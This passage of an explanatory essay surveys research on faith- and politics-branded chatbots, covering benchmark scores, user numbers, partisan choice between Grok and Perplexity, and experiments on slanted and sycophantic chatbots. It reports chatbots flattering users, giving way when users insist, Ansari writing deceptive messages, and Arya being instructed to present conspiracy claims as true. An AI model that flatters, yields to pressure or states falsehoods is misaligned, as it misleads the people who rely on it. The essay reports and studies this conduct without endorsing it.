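Ansari has a clear advantage when the models have no information about the user. It scored 0.74 higher than the model it runs on, so its maker's additions have a large effect. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook it once the models received the statement about the user's faith. With the guide, plain Gemini did about as well as Ansari, even on questions about Islamic practice such as prayer and fasting, where a library of religious texts should help most.

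These results may also help explain Gloo's 17-point drop. Telling GPT-5.5 that the user was a Muslim raised its score by 0.46, while adding the guide raised it by only another 0.13. If Christian advice works the same way, much of what Gloo calls procedural secularism may occur because the chatbot hasn't been told that the user is Christian. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment showed a similar effect in politics. Qwen3-235B had the lowest scores here, although a version of it led Gloo's December ranking, so a model that does well on one faith's test may not do well on another's.

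The study has several weaknesses as a test of branding. It isn't independent, because Kadous and Olsen used the benchmark to improve Ansari as well as to grade it. Besides telling the models to answer as a Muslim, the guide draws on the same account of the Prophet's teaching method that defines the top of the scale, so it partly describes the answers the judges score highly. The judges were also models from Anthropic and Google, which made some of the systems being tested.

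The scoring also sometimes depends on a disputable reading of Islam. In one dilemma, a user wants to reconcile two brothers by telling each kind words that the other never said. Ansari found a genuine teaching that permits a well-meant untruth to make peace, praised the plan and wrote the false messages. Gemini, following the guide, refused and offered truthful messages instead. Kadous and Olsen say that Ansari misapplied the teaching, but some Muslims might think it was meant for this situation.

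Ansari also shared a weakness with Gemini, the model it is built on. When users insisted or made a personal appeal, the advice of both got worse by nearly the same amount. Adding one instruction to hold firm raised Ansari's score from 0.48 to 0.84 without any information about the user, which matched the best general-purpose models with the guide. This is an advantage of a branded product, since a Muslim who opens Ansari doesn't have to state his faith or find a page of instructions that its maker has already built in.

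Researchers could run the same comparison for Catholics at little cost. They could ask the same questions of Magisterium AI and a general-purpose model told to answer as a faithful Catholic, then have theologians mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For the test to be fair, they would also have to check the citations, since Magisterium AI's maker mainly claims that users can trace an answer to a Church document.

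## Who chooses a chatbot that shares their values

A general-purpose chatbot that knows who is asking can come close to one built for that person's community, so people can often get answers that match their values without a special product. The evidence on whether they want one anyway is mixed. In surveys, Americans of both parties tend to say they don't want a chatbot that flatters their politics. But when researchers offered only a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, most liberals and most conservatives chose the one closer to their own politics. In daily life, chatbots built for particular communities appear to have a tiny audience compared with ChatGPT's.

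### Counting users

Nearly all the user numbers for branded chatbots come from their makers, who rarely define a user. Longbeard says that Magisterium AI has reached millions of people, while a 2024 Christian Post headline put the number at over 180,000. If both are right, the audience grew at least tenfold. But "reached" could include everyone who ever opened the website, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Acutis AI's claim of 5,000 users is easier to believe because it is more modest. Andrew Torba offered no support for his claim that Gab gained 100,000 new users a week just after a launch, when curiosity is highest.

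OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That is also a company's claim. Even if Magisterium AI had two million weekly users, ChatGPT would have 400 times as many.

It is fairer to compare only religious questions. People ask ChatGPT 70 million questions about religion each week, according to a count Rabey cites. Magisterium AI would need 14 million weekly users to match that if its typical user asked five questions a week. Many of ChatGPT's questions come from people a Catholic product isn't meant for, so Magisterium AI could be doing well among Catholics with fewer users. But most believers who consult a chatbot about religion probably use a general-purpose one.

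Gloo went public in November 2025, so it has to publish audited accounts. These are more reliable than a press release for judging whether churches and ministries will pay for its products, but they are poor evidence of how many believers use its chatbots, because a church can pay for a chatbot that hardly any of its members open. Gloo's revenue can also rise when it buys another company, as when it bought Faith Assistant.

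The best independent figures are for Grok, because it answers in public on X, where anyone can prompt it by tagging its account. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from the first three months after Grok arrived on X in March 2025. About 37% of the requests were for information, 18% asked Grok to verify a claim, 12.5% sought its opinion or support in an argument, and 10% were jokes. Most of the requests were not in English.

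About 77% of the people in the sample had tagged Grok only once, which Bobek and colleagues describe as widespread but shallow adoption. That percentage is probably too high, because someone who tagged Grok five times might easily appear in a random sample only once. Even so, many people can tag Grok without adopting it as their regular chatbot.

### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Perplexity, whose answer engine runs Truth Search, also has an account on X that users can tag. Someone who doubts a post can ask either Grok or Perplexity about it without leaving the page. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered the English-language fact-checking requests that users made to the two accounts between February and September 2025. The users chose which chatbot to ask without knowing that researchers would study their requests.

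The count of requests changed as the researchers revised the paper. An early report by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put it at almost 1.4 million, and the February 2026 version of the paper gave 1,671,841. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives 1,555,275 in its September 2026 version, which has two more authors and a new title. The totals differ by up to a fifth, but in both the February and September versions, people who asked Grok were more likely to be Republican and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democratic.

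X doesn't record its users' party, so the researchers had to infer it, and any method of doing so will mislabel some people. The finding also needs to be compared with the party mix of everyone who argues about politics on X. If most of them are Republicans, most people who tag Grok will be Republicans too, whatever they think of Grok.

Two studies suggest the baseline partisan mix on X. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) used national election surveys and found that by 2024 Republicans and Democrats were close to equal among X's users, while the balance of posting had moved to the Republican side. Replies matter more here, because Bobek and colleagues found that 80% of requests to Grok were replies in an existing conversation. *F\*\*\* You Biden* (2026) classified about 1.85 million replies to Democratic and Republican posts on X. Accounts labelled Republican wrote 66% of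 the replies to Democratic posts and 58% of the replies to Republican ones. Overall, about 63% of the replies came from Republican accounts and 25% from Democratic accounts, with the rest from accounts that were unlabelled or neither.

Grok's users may have leaned Republican largely because of who replies to political posts on X. That can't explain why Perplexity's users leaned Democratic, since they came from the same platform. Either Democrats were avoiding Grok, or something about Perplexity appealed to them more. The comparison isn't perfect, because people ask for fact-checks about more than party politics, but it is good evidence that party affects which chatbot people ask.

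A request for a fact-check isn't always a sign of trust. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a tenth of all those that used phrases such as "is this true". They used another model to classify whether each request was sincere, and it labeled 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok under a post to mock the person who wrote it. They are using Grok to argue, and may not care whether its answers fit their politics.

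In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues report that users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans than by Democrats, and that both chatbots were more likely to rate Republican posts as inaccurate. A conservative who picks Grok for its anti-woke reputation may therefore see it contradict conservatives fairly often.

The choice between the two chatbots still affects the answer. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false.

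Neither chatbot is clearly more accurate. In the February version, which used 100 posts, Grok's account on X agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The September version used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok-3, the model of that period, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By that measure, Grok was about as likely to agree with a fact-checker as another fact-checker was, partly because the fact-checkers often disagreed about these posts.

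The February version also describes an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as a professional fact-check does in similar studies. When the researchers revealed which chatbot had written the fact-check, reactions to Grok's split by party, while reactions to Perplexity's did not. A conservative brand may therefore make some readers more receptive to the same text and others less.

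### A choice between a left and a right chatbot

People on X choose between two commercial products that differ in many ways besides politics. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that differed only in slant. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web to check news headlines. One had instructions to reflect a left-leaning ideology and could cite only left-leaning news outlets, and the other had the same setup for the right. They took the outlets' leanings from AllSides, the ratings service that Rozado used.

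Each chatbot had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, keep its answer under 300 words, and cite at least three sources from its own side. Both also had to cite one or two fact-checking organisations, such as Snopes, where possible. A blue or red badge beside each citation showed the source's politics.

The headlines came from the previous six months, and half of them were false. A separate group of 356 people had rated how good each headline would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true, so the researchers could also balance the headlines politically.

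In the first experiment, 412 American adults rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four of the headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, in random order, and rated their trust again after each conversation. In the second experiment, 293 adults chose one of the chatbots and used it for all eight headlines.

The researchers gave participants a list of the news outlets each chatbot would use, without ever calling the chatbots liberal or conservative. The left chatbot's list had MSNBC, Mother Jones, The Guardian, The Daily Beast and The Huffington Post. The right chatbot's had Fox News, Newsmax, Breitbart, The Daily Caller and The American Conservative.

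In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

| Users | Left chatbot | Right chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 liberals | 89 | 11 |
| 100 moderates | 75 | 25 |
| 100 conservatives | 36 | 64 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

The left chatbot would have 200 users, twice as many as the right chatbot, and they would be more politically mixed. Fewer than half would be liberals, and 36 would be conservatives. Nearly two-thirds of the right chatbot's 100 users would be conservatives, and only 11 would be liberals. So a free choice between the two would only partly sort people by politics, and liberals would be much less likely than conservatives to choose the other side's chatbot.

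The figure for conservatives is fairly rough because it rests on roughly 106 people, about 36% of the participants. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 73%. Even 73% would be well below the share of liberals who chose the left chatbot.

The experiment also left out the option most people have in real life, a chatbot with no declared slant. Moderates had to choose a slanted one, and so did liberals and conservatives who might have preferred plain GPT-5.1. The result shows which slanted chatbot people prefer when they must have one, but not how many would give up ChatGPT for either. Participants were also paid for about 20 minutes of checking headlines, and they might choose differently if they wanted a companion for a year or advice about a divorce.

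### What the chatbots did to trust

A study by He and colleagues found little sign that people who pick a chatbot from their own side trust only that side's answers. On average, both chatbots changed how much people trusted a headline, and most of the change depended on the verdict. The table gives the average change on the five-point scale.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headline, experiment 1 | True headline, experiment 2 | False headline, experiment 1 | False headline, experiment 2 |
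|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People were somewhat harder to convince that a false headline was true, but their trust in those headlines still rose. Participants therefore had limited ability to tell when the chatbot was wrong, even though they could see its sources and ask it as many questions as they liked.

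Wrong answers were fairly rare. The left chatbot gave the correct verdict on 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right chatbot did so on 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. The researchers think the requirement to consult fact-checkers helped. Arya is instructed to treat some falsehoods as true, so it might mislead its users much more often, and these results give little reason to expect users to notice.

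Sharing the chatbot's politics made a small difference, and only for true headlines. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose more when the chatbot was congruent, meaning it leaned the same way as the participant. He and colleagues measured the gap with Cliff's delta, which was 0.11. This means that if one rating change were picked at random from the congruent conversations and one from the incongruent conversations, the chance that the congruent one is larger would exceed the chance that it is smaller by 11 percentage points.

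The effect depended on the headline too. The researchers placed participants, chatbots and headlines on seven-point political scales, using each participant's own view of where the chatbot stood. In their statistical model for true headlines, each extra step between the participant and the chatbot changed the gain in trust by

$$0.099 - 0.051h$$

where *h* is the number of steps between the participant and the headline. When a headline is one step away, the result is slightly positive, so a more distant chatbot does no harm. When it is four steps away, the result is −0.105. A participant who saw the chatbot as four steps away would then gain about 0.4 points less trust than one who thought the chatbot shared their position. That would be a sizeable part of the average gain, for people at the extremes.

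This formula assumes that every step counts equally, and a more direct comparison gives a different result. He and colleagues sorted participants by whether they saw the chatbot as close to them, far away or in between. For true headlines that were politically distant, the middle group gained more trust than the group who saw the chatbot as far away. The group who saw it as close did not differ significantly from either. The evidence that a chatbot seen as close is especially persuasive is therefore weak, and the clearest result favours one that seems fairly moderate. This is a problem for makers who hope that a chatbot sharing their community's values will help it accept unwelcome facts.

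The second experiment didn't find the same pattern, probably because most participants chose a chatbot near their own position, which left few distant pairings to compare. But it raised another concern about choice, because after participants used the chatbots they had chosen, conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press less than liberals did, counting only correct verdicts. The two groups had started with about the same trust in these headlines, and no such gap appeared in the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots.

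The gap was small, and trust rose in both groups. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes may partly explain the differences between the parties. But participants saw those sites in both experiments, so that distrust doesn't obviously explain why a gap appeared only in the second. Perhaps the right-leaning chatbot's explanations were less convincing about these headlines, and more conservatives relied on it when they could choose. The gap could also be due to chance, since the two experiments used different people.

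These results seem to conflict with the Grok experiment, where reactions split by party once the name was revealed. Branding may explain the difference. He and colleagues' chatbots had no name, owner or history, so participants could judge them only by their sources and answers, whereas Grok is closely associated with Elon Musk. If a chatbot's reputation affects people more than its slant does, adding a famous political name could make it less useful to half the country even if its answers stayed the same.

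### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that most Americans would rather have a neutral chatbot than one that takes their side. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes a study he did with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer on how Americans perceive political slant in the main models available by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed not to want chatbots that flatter them and keep them in echo chambers. Even Democrats thought that almost all the models leaned left on contentious questions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison 2025), an earlier article on Hall's research, reports that many models can be prompted to take a more neutral stance, and that more users trust them when they do.

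These findings are consistent with the choices He and colleagues observed. Conservatives who would most like a neutral chatbot may reasonably choose a right-leaning one if the only alternative leans left. Those who think ChatGPT leans left might also expect the conservative chatbot to be neutral, and may see it as a correction rather than an echo chamber.

Survey answers may also be unreliable, because few people like to admit that they want flattery. Someone who rates a balanced answer highly may still prefer to spend the evening with a chatbot that agrees with him, since trusting a chatbot is different from enjoying it, and makers can sell a chatbot on either basis.

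Hall's study also found that people judged Grok the most left-wing of the models in its answers to contentious political questions. In the same year, Republicans on X favored Grok. They may have had non-political reasons, or they may have been asking about facts on which Grok's opinions hardly mattered. But if they chose it because they thought it shared their values, many were relying on its reputation, while other Americans who judged its answers saw a left-wing slant.

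There is less evidence on what believers want. Wingate and colleagues asked people whether they expected religion to come up in a chatbot's answers, but not whether they would switch to a chatbot built on their faith. A person might expect ChatGPT to mention prayer in an answer about grief and be satisfied with that. The survey also covered adults in general, so it can't show what a devout Catholic or a practising Muslim would prefer.

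Religious leaders' views are also a poor guide to what ordinary believers think. Nearly all the leaders in the British study objected to AI in spiritual life, but their members may not share the objection. The personal questions people ask Magisterium AI suggest that some don't. But those users had already chosen a Catholic product, so their questions are better evidence of what they want from it than of how many Catholics want it at all.

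A useful survey would describe three options to believers: ChatGPT as it is, ChatGPT told to answer from the perspective of their faith, and a chatbot their church had approved. Many might choose the second once they knew about it. Others might want the third because they trust their church to check the answers, and instructing ChatGPT doesn't provide that check.

### Why people choose as they do

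Makers of branded chatbots prefer to explain people's choices by shared values, and there is evidence for this explanation. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning chatbot, compared with only 11% of liberals. Something connected with politics must explain this 53-point gap, which the researchers note fits an earlier finding that people tend to select fact-checkers who confirm what they already think.

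But the participants chose from lists of news outlets. A conservative who watches Fox News may have picked the chatbot that cites it because he knows and trusts the channel, without wanting a chatbot with a conservative personality. Liberals could have chosen the one that cites The Guardian for the same reason. Because the outlets were the main clue to each chatbot's politics, the experiment can't show whether participants preferred familiar sources or shared opinions.

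Three-quarters of moderates chose the left chatbot, though they should have split about evenly if people simply chose the chatbot closest to their own politics. This suggests that the outlets' reputations mattered. Moderates may have thought *The Guardian* more reliable than Breitbart, or many of them may have leaned left without calling themselves liberal. The 36% of conservatives who chose the left chatbot might also have been thinking about reliability, or been curious how the other side would interpret the headlines. A right-leaning list of *The Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages and *National Review* might have attracted more moderates than one with Newsmax.

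People can also use a chatbot out of habit or convenience and appear to have chosen it for its politics. X offers Grok to anyone reading a post, and Truth Social and Gab do the same with Truth Search and Arya. A Truth Social user who opens Truth Search has chosen a conservative social network that includes the chatbot.

Speed probably helps Grok too. On Community Notes, X's own system for correcting posts, volunteers write notes that appear only if enough raters find them helpful. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok typically replied within about a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about ever displayed a note, and the note typically appeared about seven hours after the first question to Grok. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that note-writing, rating and requests for notes all fell below their expected trend in the three months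 after Grok's launch. Some users may have switched to Grok because it was faster, regardless of its politics.

Distrust of Grok may explain why Perplexity's users on X leaned Democratic. Convenience can't, since tagging either chatbot takes about the same effort. A Democrat who dislikes Musk can ask Perplexity without having any particular view of it. Reactions to a fact-check split once people knew that Grok had written it, which suggests that Grok's name matters to partisans. On the right, some of GIPPR's users may likewise have wanted mainly to get away from ChatGPT.

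If people choose these chatbots mainly because they distrust the mainstream ones, demand depends on what the big companies do. A conservative who left ChatGPT because he thought it was unfair to him might return if it became fairer. A Catholic who wants answers from the Catechism, with a reference she can look up, has less reason to return, because greater fairness would not provide that.

Someone other than the user often chooses a religious chatbot. Gloo supplies chatbots to churches, which put them on their websites, and the Cooney brothers market Acutis AI to parents who want to see what their children write. A teenager who asks Acutis AI about fractions counts as a user, even if a parent was probably the one who wanted a Catholic chatbot.

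## What these chatbots do to moral discussion between groups

A chatbot can affect people who never use it, because its users argue with relatives, colleagues and neighbours who consult something else. Suppose a Catholic who uses Magisterium AI and a progressive who uses ChatGPT are discussing whether their state should allow assisted dying. Their discussion will be more productive if they accept some of the same facts, such as how often patients who ask for it mention pain and how often they mention being a burden. They also need to understand each other's words, since "dignity" may mean the worth of every human life to one of them and control over one's own death to the other. And each has to be willing to hear the other's reasons and admit when one has some force, even if neither changes position.

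Branded chatbots could damage any of these. Arya's instructions about the 2020 election leave its users with fewer facts in common with everyone else. A chatbot that always uses a community's words in the community's own sense gives members no practice in explaining themselves to outsiders. Dennis Petri worries most about willingness to listen. In an essay for Christian Daily International, he says that polarization used to mean people couldn't agree on answers, whereas now the tool they consult is already biased towards one side before they ask anything. He calls this "outsourcing your confirmation bias" (confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes).

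The same products could also help. The progressive could ask Magisterium AI what Catholics mean by dignity and get an answer with sources, at any hour, without starting an argument. Researchers have partly tested both possibilities, though mostly with chatbots they built for their studies.

### Hearing only one side

Most research on one-sided chatbots concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version instructed to affirm their views, and some with a version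 instructed to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is a problem for makers who treat a large collection of sources as the sign of a serious product. A chatbot that cites only conservative research in a measured tone might make its users' attitudes more extreme than one that praises their opinions and cites nothing.

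A much smaller experiment also suggests that disagreement changes people's opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had 83 people talk with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave a balanced account. About 59% of the people with the opposing chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 33% for the reinforcing one and 31% for the balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and only the difference between the opposing and balanced groups was statistically significant.

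The largest study of chatbots' everyday agreeableness, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found something different. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary model, or after chatting with one prompted to be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If those leaning towards generosity gave $6 on average and those leaning against gave $2, the gap would be $4.

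The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). The more sycophantic model narrowed the gap less, but it didn't significantly widen it compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected polarization.

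These findings conflict less than they seem to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in the Rathje experiments did not affect political attitudes, and only the versions with special instructions sometimes did. The ordinary model in their own study still raised some arguments against the user's leaning, and they think this information had more effect than the flattery. Most of their tasks also had little to do with party loyalty. A branded chatbot that omits all opposing arguments is closer to the agreeable chatbots in the Rathje experiments, while one that states a conservative conclusion after a fair account of the alternatives is closer to the model Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

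Sycophancy is also an imperfect stand-in for branding because a sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever the user thinks, whereas a chatbot committed to Catholic teaching may tell a Catholic that he is wrong. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study of 2,405 people in which one conversation with a sycophantic model made them up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with a model prompted to be the opposite of sycophantic, so the study doesn't show the effect of consulting a chatbot rather than nobody. Still, a Christian or Muslim chatbot that held firm on the duty to seek forgiveness could improve discussion between people in this respect. Holding firm is difficult, though, as Ansari's advice got worse when users insisted.

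### How agreement could add up

Hundreds of conversations with a chatbot may matter more than any single one. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of how this could happen. A user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. The model assumes the user is Bayesian, meaning that he adjusts his confidence by a fixed rule when he receives evidence, and that he counts each friendly reply as evidence.

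A simple version shows how quickly this could work. If each reply multiplies the user's odds of being right by *r*, then after *n* replies the odds are

$$O_n = O_0 \times r^n$$

Someone who starts out 50% confident has odds of 1. If each reply multiplies his odds by 1.1, he will be about 72% confident after 10 replies and 99% confident after 50, without having learned anything about the world.

The article calls this spiral "structurally guaranteed", even for a sceptical user. But the calculation depends on the user treating every reply as fresh evidence. Someone who knows that GIPPR will always give a conservative answer should learn almost nothing from the fiftieth one. This is the best argument for a label. The model can't show whether people discount a chatbot's answers in this way.

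### When the slant is someone else's

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether slanted chatbots also sway people with opposing politics. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, without saying that any version was slanted. Participants asked the chatbot about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They also played a mayor dividing money among four public services.

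On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot had less than half the odds of such a shift, compared with Republicans who used the neutral one. The opinions of Republicans who used the conservative chatbot didn't shift significantly, probably because they already agreed with it.

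The budget task gave clearer results. The table shows, in percentage points of the budget, how people changed their allocations after talking to the chatbot from the other side.

| Public service | Democrats, conservative chatbot | Republicans, liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All but the last of these changes were statistically significant. They suggest that people who use a slanted chatbot for its convenience, including the conservatives who chose the left-leaning fact-checker in He and colleagues' experiment, could drift towards its politics. They also count against the fear that people will simply dismiss a chatbot from the other camp.

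Participants who noticed the slant were no less influenced by it in their decisions than those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The comparison between those who noticed and those who didn't shows only a correlation, because Fisher and colleagues didn't assign people to notice. Participants also had to detect the slant for themselves, whereas users of a branded chatbot are told its slant.

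### Distrusting the other side's referee

Announcing a chatbot's slant weakens its influence on opponents. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic policy on which they disagreed with most academic economists. Beforehand, some read a message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. One version of the message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party, Donald Trump for Democrats and Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

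*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the respondent's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. People who read the warning pushed back more and engaged less receptively, but most of the persuasive effect remained.

This is partly good news for the makers of political chatbots, who argue that an open slant is more honest than a hidden one, because a label can give opponents some protection against propaganda. But the people in this experiment were resisting what most economists believe. If a conservative and a progressive cite their chatbots in an argument about tariffs, and each has learned to discount the other's chatbot, they will give less weight to correct answers as well as false ones.

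People may also apply this suspicion unevenly. Participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. A user could therefore see his own side's chatbot as fair and the other side's as partisan, even if the two had the same instructions with the party names reversed. A shared chatbot doesn't necessarily solve this, since Grok's fact-checks divided the parties once people knew they came from Grok.

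### Fixed texts and moral change

A religious chatbot that reports what its community has already written may give little help to members who think the community should change its views.

A chatbot that draws only on a community's official documents could leave out dissenting views that the community later accepts. The Catholic Church's teaching on religious freedom is an example. In 1832 Pope Gregory XVI condemned the idea that everyone should have liberty of conscience. In the 1950s John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, argued for a right to religious freedom, and his superiors told him to stop publishing on the subject. He later helped draft the Second Vatican Council's 1965 declaration affirming that right. In 1955, such a chatbot would have told a Catholic, correctly, that the Church had rejected the idea, but it would have had no reason to mention Murray.

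If millions of Catholics had consulted a chatbot that promised only settled answers, priests and teachers might have heard fewer questions about the old teaching, and Murray's arguments might have spread more slowly. This is speculation, but the effect is plausible. Such a chatbot could slow discussion between communities as well as within them, because members often adopt arguments that came from outsiders. Murray, for example, drew heavily on American Catholics' experience of living alongside Protestants.

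A chatbot's library of source texts can also help people argue for a change in teaching. Opponents of slavery and of racial segregation argued from the Bible, and a tool that finds every passage on justice for the poor would have helped them. If the library includes old documents, users who think to ask can also learn that teaching has changed before. Once a church revises a teaching, as the Catholic Church did with the death penalty under Pope Francis in 2018, a chatbot's maker can update the library in an afternoon, while some parishes may use old textbooks for years. So a chatbot may slow the debate that leads to a change, but help members learn about the change sooner once it is made.

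Many believers would also object to the assumption that change is improvement. A Catholic who thinks the Church's teaching on abortion is true wants a chatbot that resists pressure to revise it. His objection is fair, but he also benefits from hearing the other side's best arguments, if only to answer them. A maker could meet both needs with a chatbot that states the current teaching first, then lists the main objections and the Church's replies.

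Political chatbots have no official doctrine to follow, as a catechism provides for a religious one, but fine-tuning can fix a movement's views as they stood at one time. In early 2023, Rozado defined the right partly by its support for free markets and military intervention, both of which many American conservatives now dispute. The answers of a model trained on that definition would still favor both. Grok carries the opposite risk, because xAI changed some of its answers within days. Its users' opinions could shift to follow an owner's preferences without any debate among conservatives.

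None of the experiments described in this section tested a religious chatbot or followed a community long enough to see whether its morals change, so both sides argue from history and from how the products work.

### Questioning the other side's chatbot

A chatbot could explain and defend the views of a small or unpopular group to outsiders. A Jehovah's Witness may be tired of explaining to colleagues why she refuses blood transfusions, and her colleagues may be too embarrassed to ask. They could instead put even their bluntest questions to a chatbot that her community had checked, as often as they liked.

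The best evidence on this use comes from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. The researchers first measured how much people dislike talking to the other party. Participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration and some number of minutes reflecting on their own death, and had to carry out their final choice. On average, they found a conversation with a person from the other party as unwelcome as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and a conversation with a chatbot speaking for that party as unwelcome as 5.06 minutes.

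In the second study, 500 people talked with such a chatbot for ten minutes about environmental policy. Democrats had wrongly thought that Republicans opposed buying green products, when the average Republican mildly supported it. Both parties' beliefs became more accurate, and warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This study had no control group, but a later one with 679 Democrats did. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 points, compared with 17 for those who discussed cats and dogs or played Space Invaders.

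The researchers then tested whether the effect carried over to real people. In the experiment, 1,069 partisans spent five minutes talking with either the other party's chatbot about immigration or a chatbot that debated cats and dogs. Each participant then had to choose between talking with a real opponent for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes. The opponent was chosen by 67% of those who had talked with the other party's chatbot, compared with 61% of those who had talked about pets. This made the odds of choosing the conversation about a third higher, though the true increase could plausibly be between 4% and 71%. People might be much less willing to talk with an opponent if they could simply close the window instead of having to reflect on death.

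Most of the added warmth disappeared within a week. In the fifth study, with 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with a Republican chatbot raised warmth by almost 10 points compared with the conversation about pets. A week later the difference was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance by the main planned test. Combining this follow-up with an earlier one showed a small lasting effect, mostly among the more extreme partisans.

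The chatbots were not especially accurate, since each expressed more extreme views on the environment than the party it represented. They still helped because many participants, particularly Democrats, had started out even further from the truth. Lira Luttges and colleagues also used software to rate the conversations, and the political chatbots stood out more for contradicting stereotypes than for being friendly.

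A commercial political chatbot might not do as well. The researchers asked their model to answer as a typical Republican or Democrat, whereas Gab instructed Arya to present the "great replacement" conspiracy theory as real. A Democrat who asked Arya what Republicans think about immigration could come away with a worse picture of them than she started with. A community that wants outsiders to understand it therefore has good reason to care how typical its chatbot's views are, and the chatbot's maker could check them against survey data on the community's members.

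### Chatbots that break with their party

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) assigned a chatbot's party and its opinion separately, although the two usually go together. In September 2025 they asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue and write down their position. Each participant then had a short conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them, which produced four combinations.

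Hostility between parties was measured as the gap between how warmly participants felt about their own party and about the other, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap before the conversation was 47.5 points. The table compares the other three combinations with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in warmth gap | Change in satisfaction (5-point scale) |
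|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | −0.71 |

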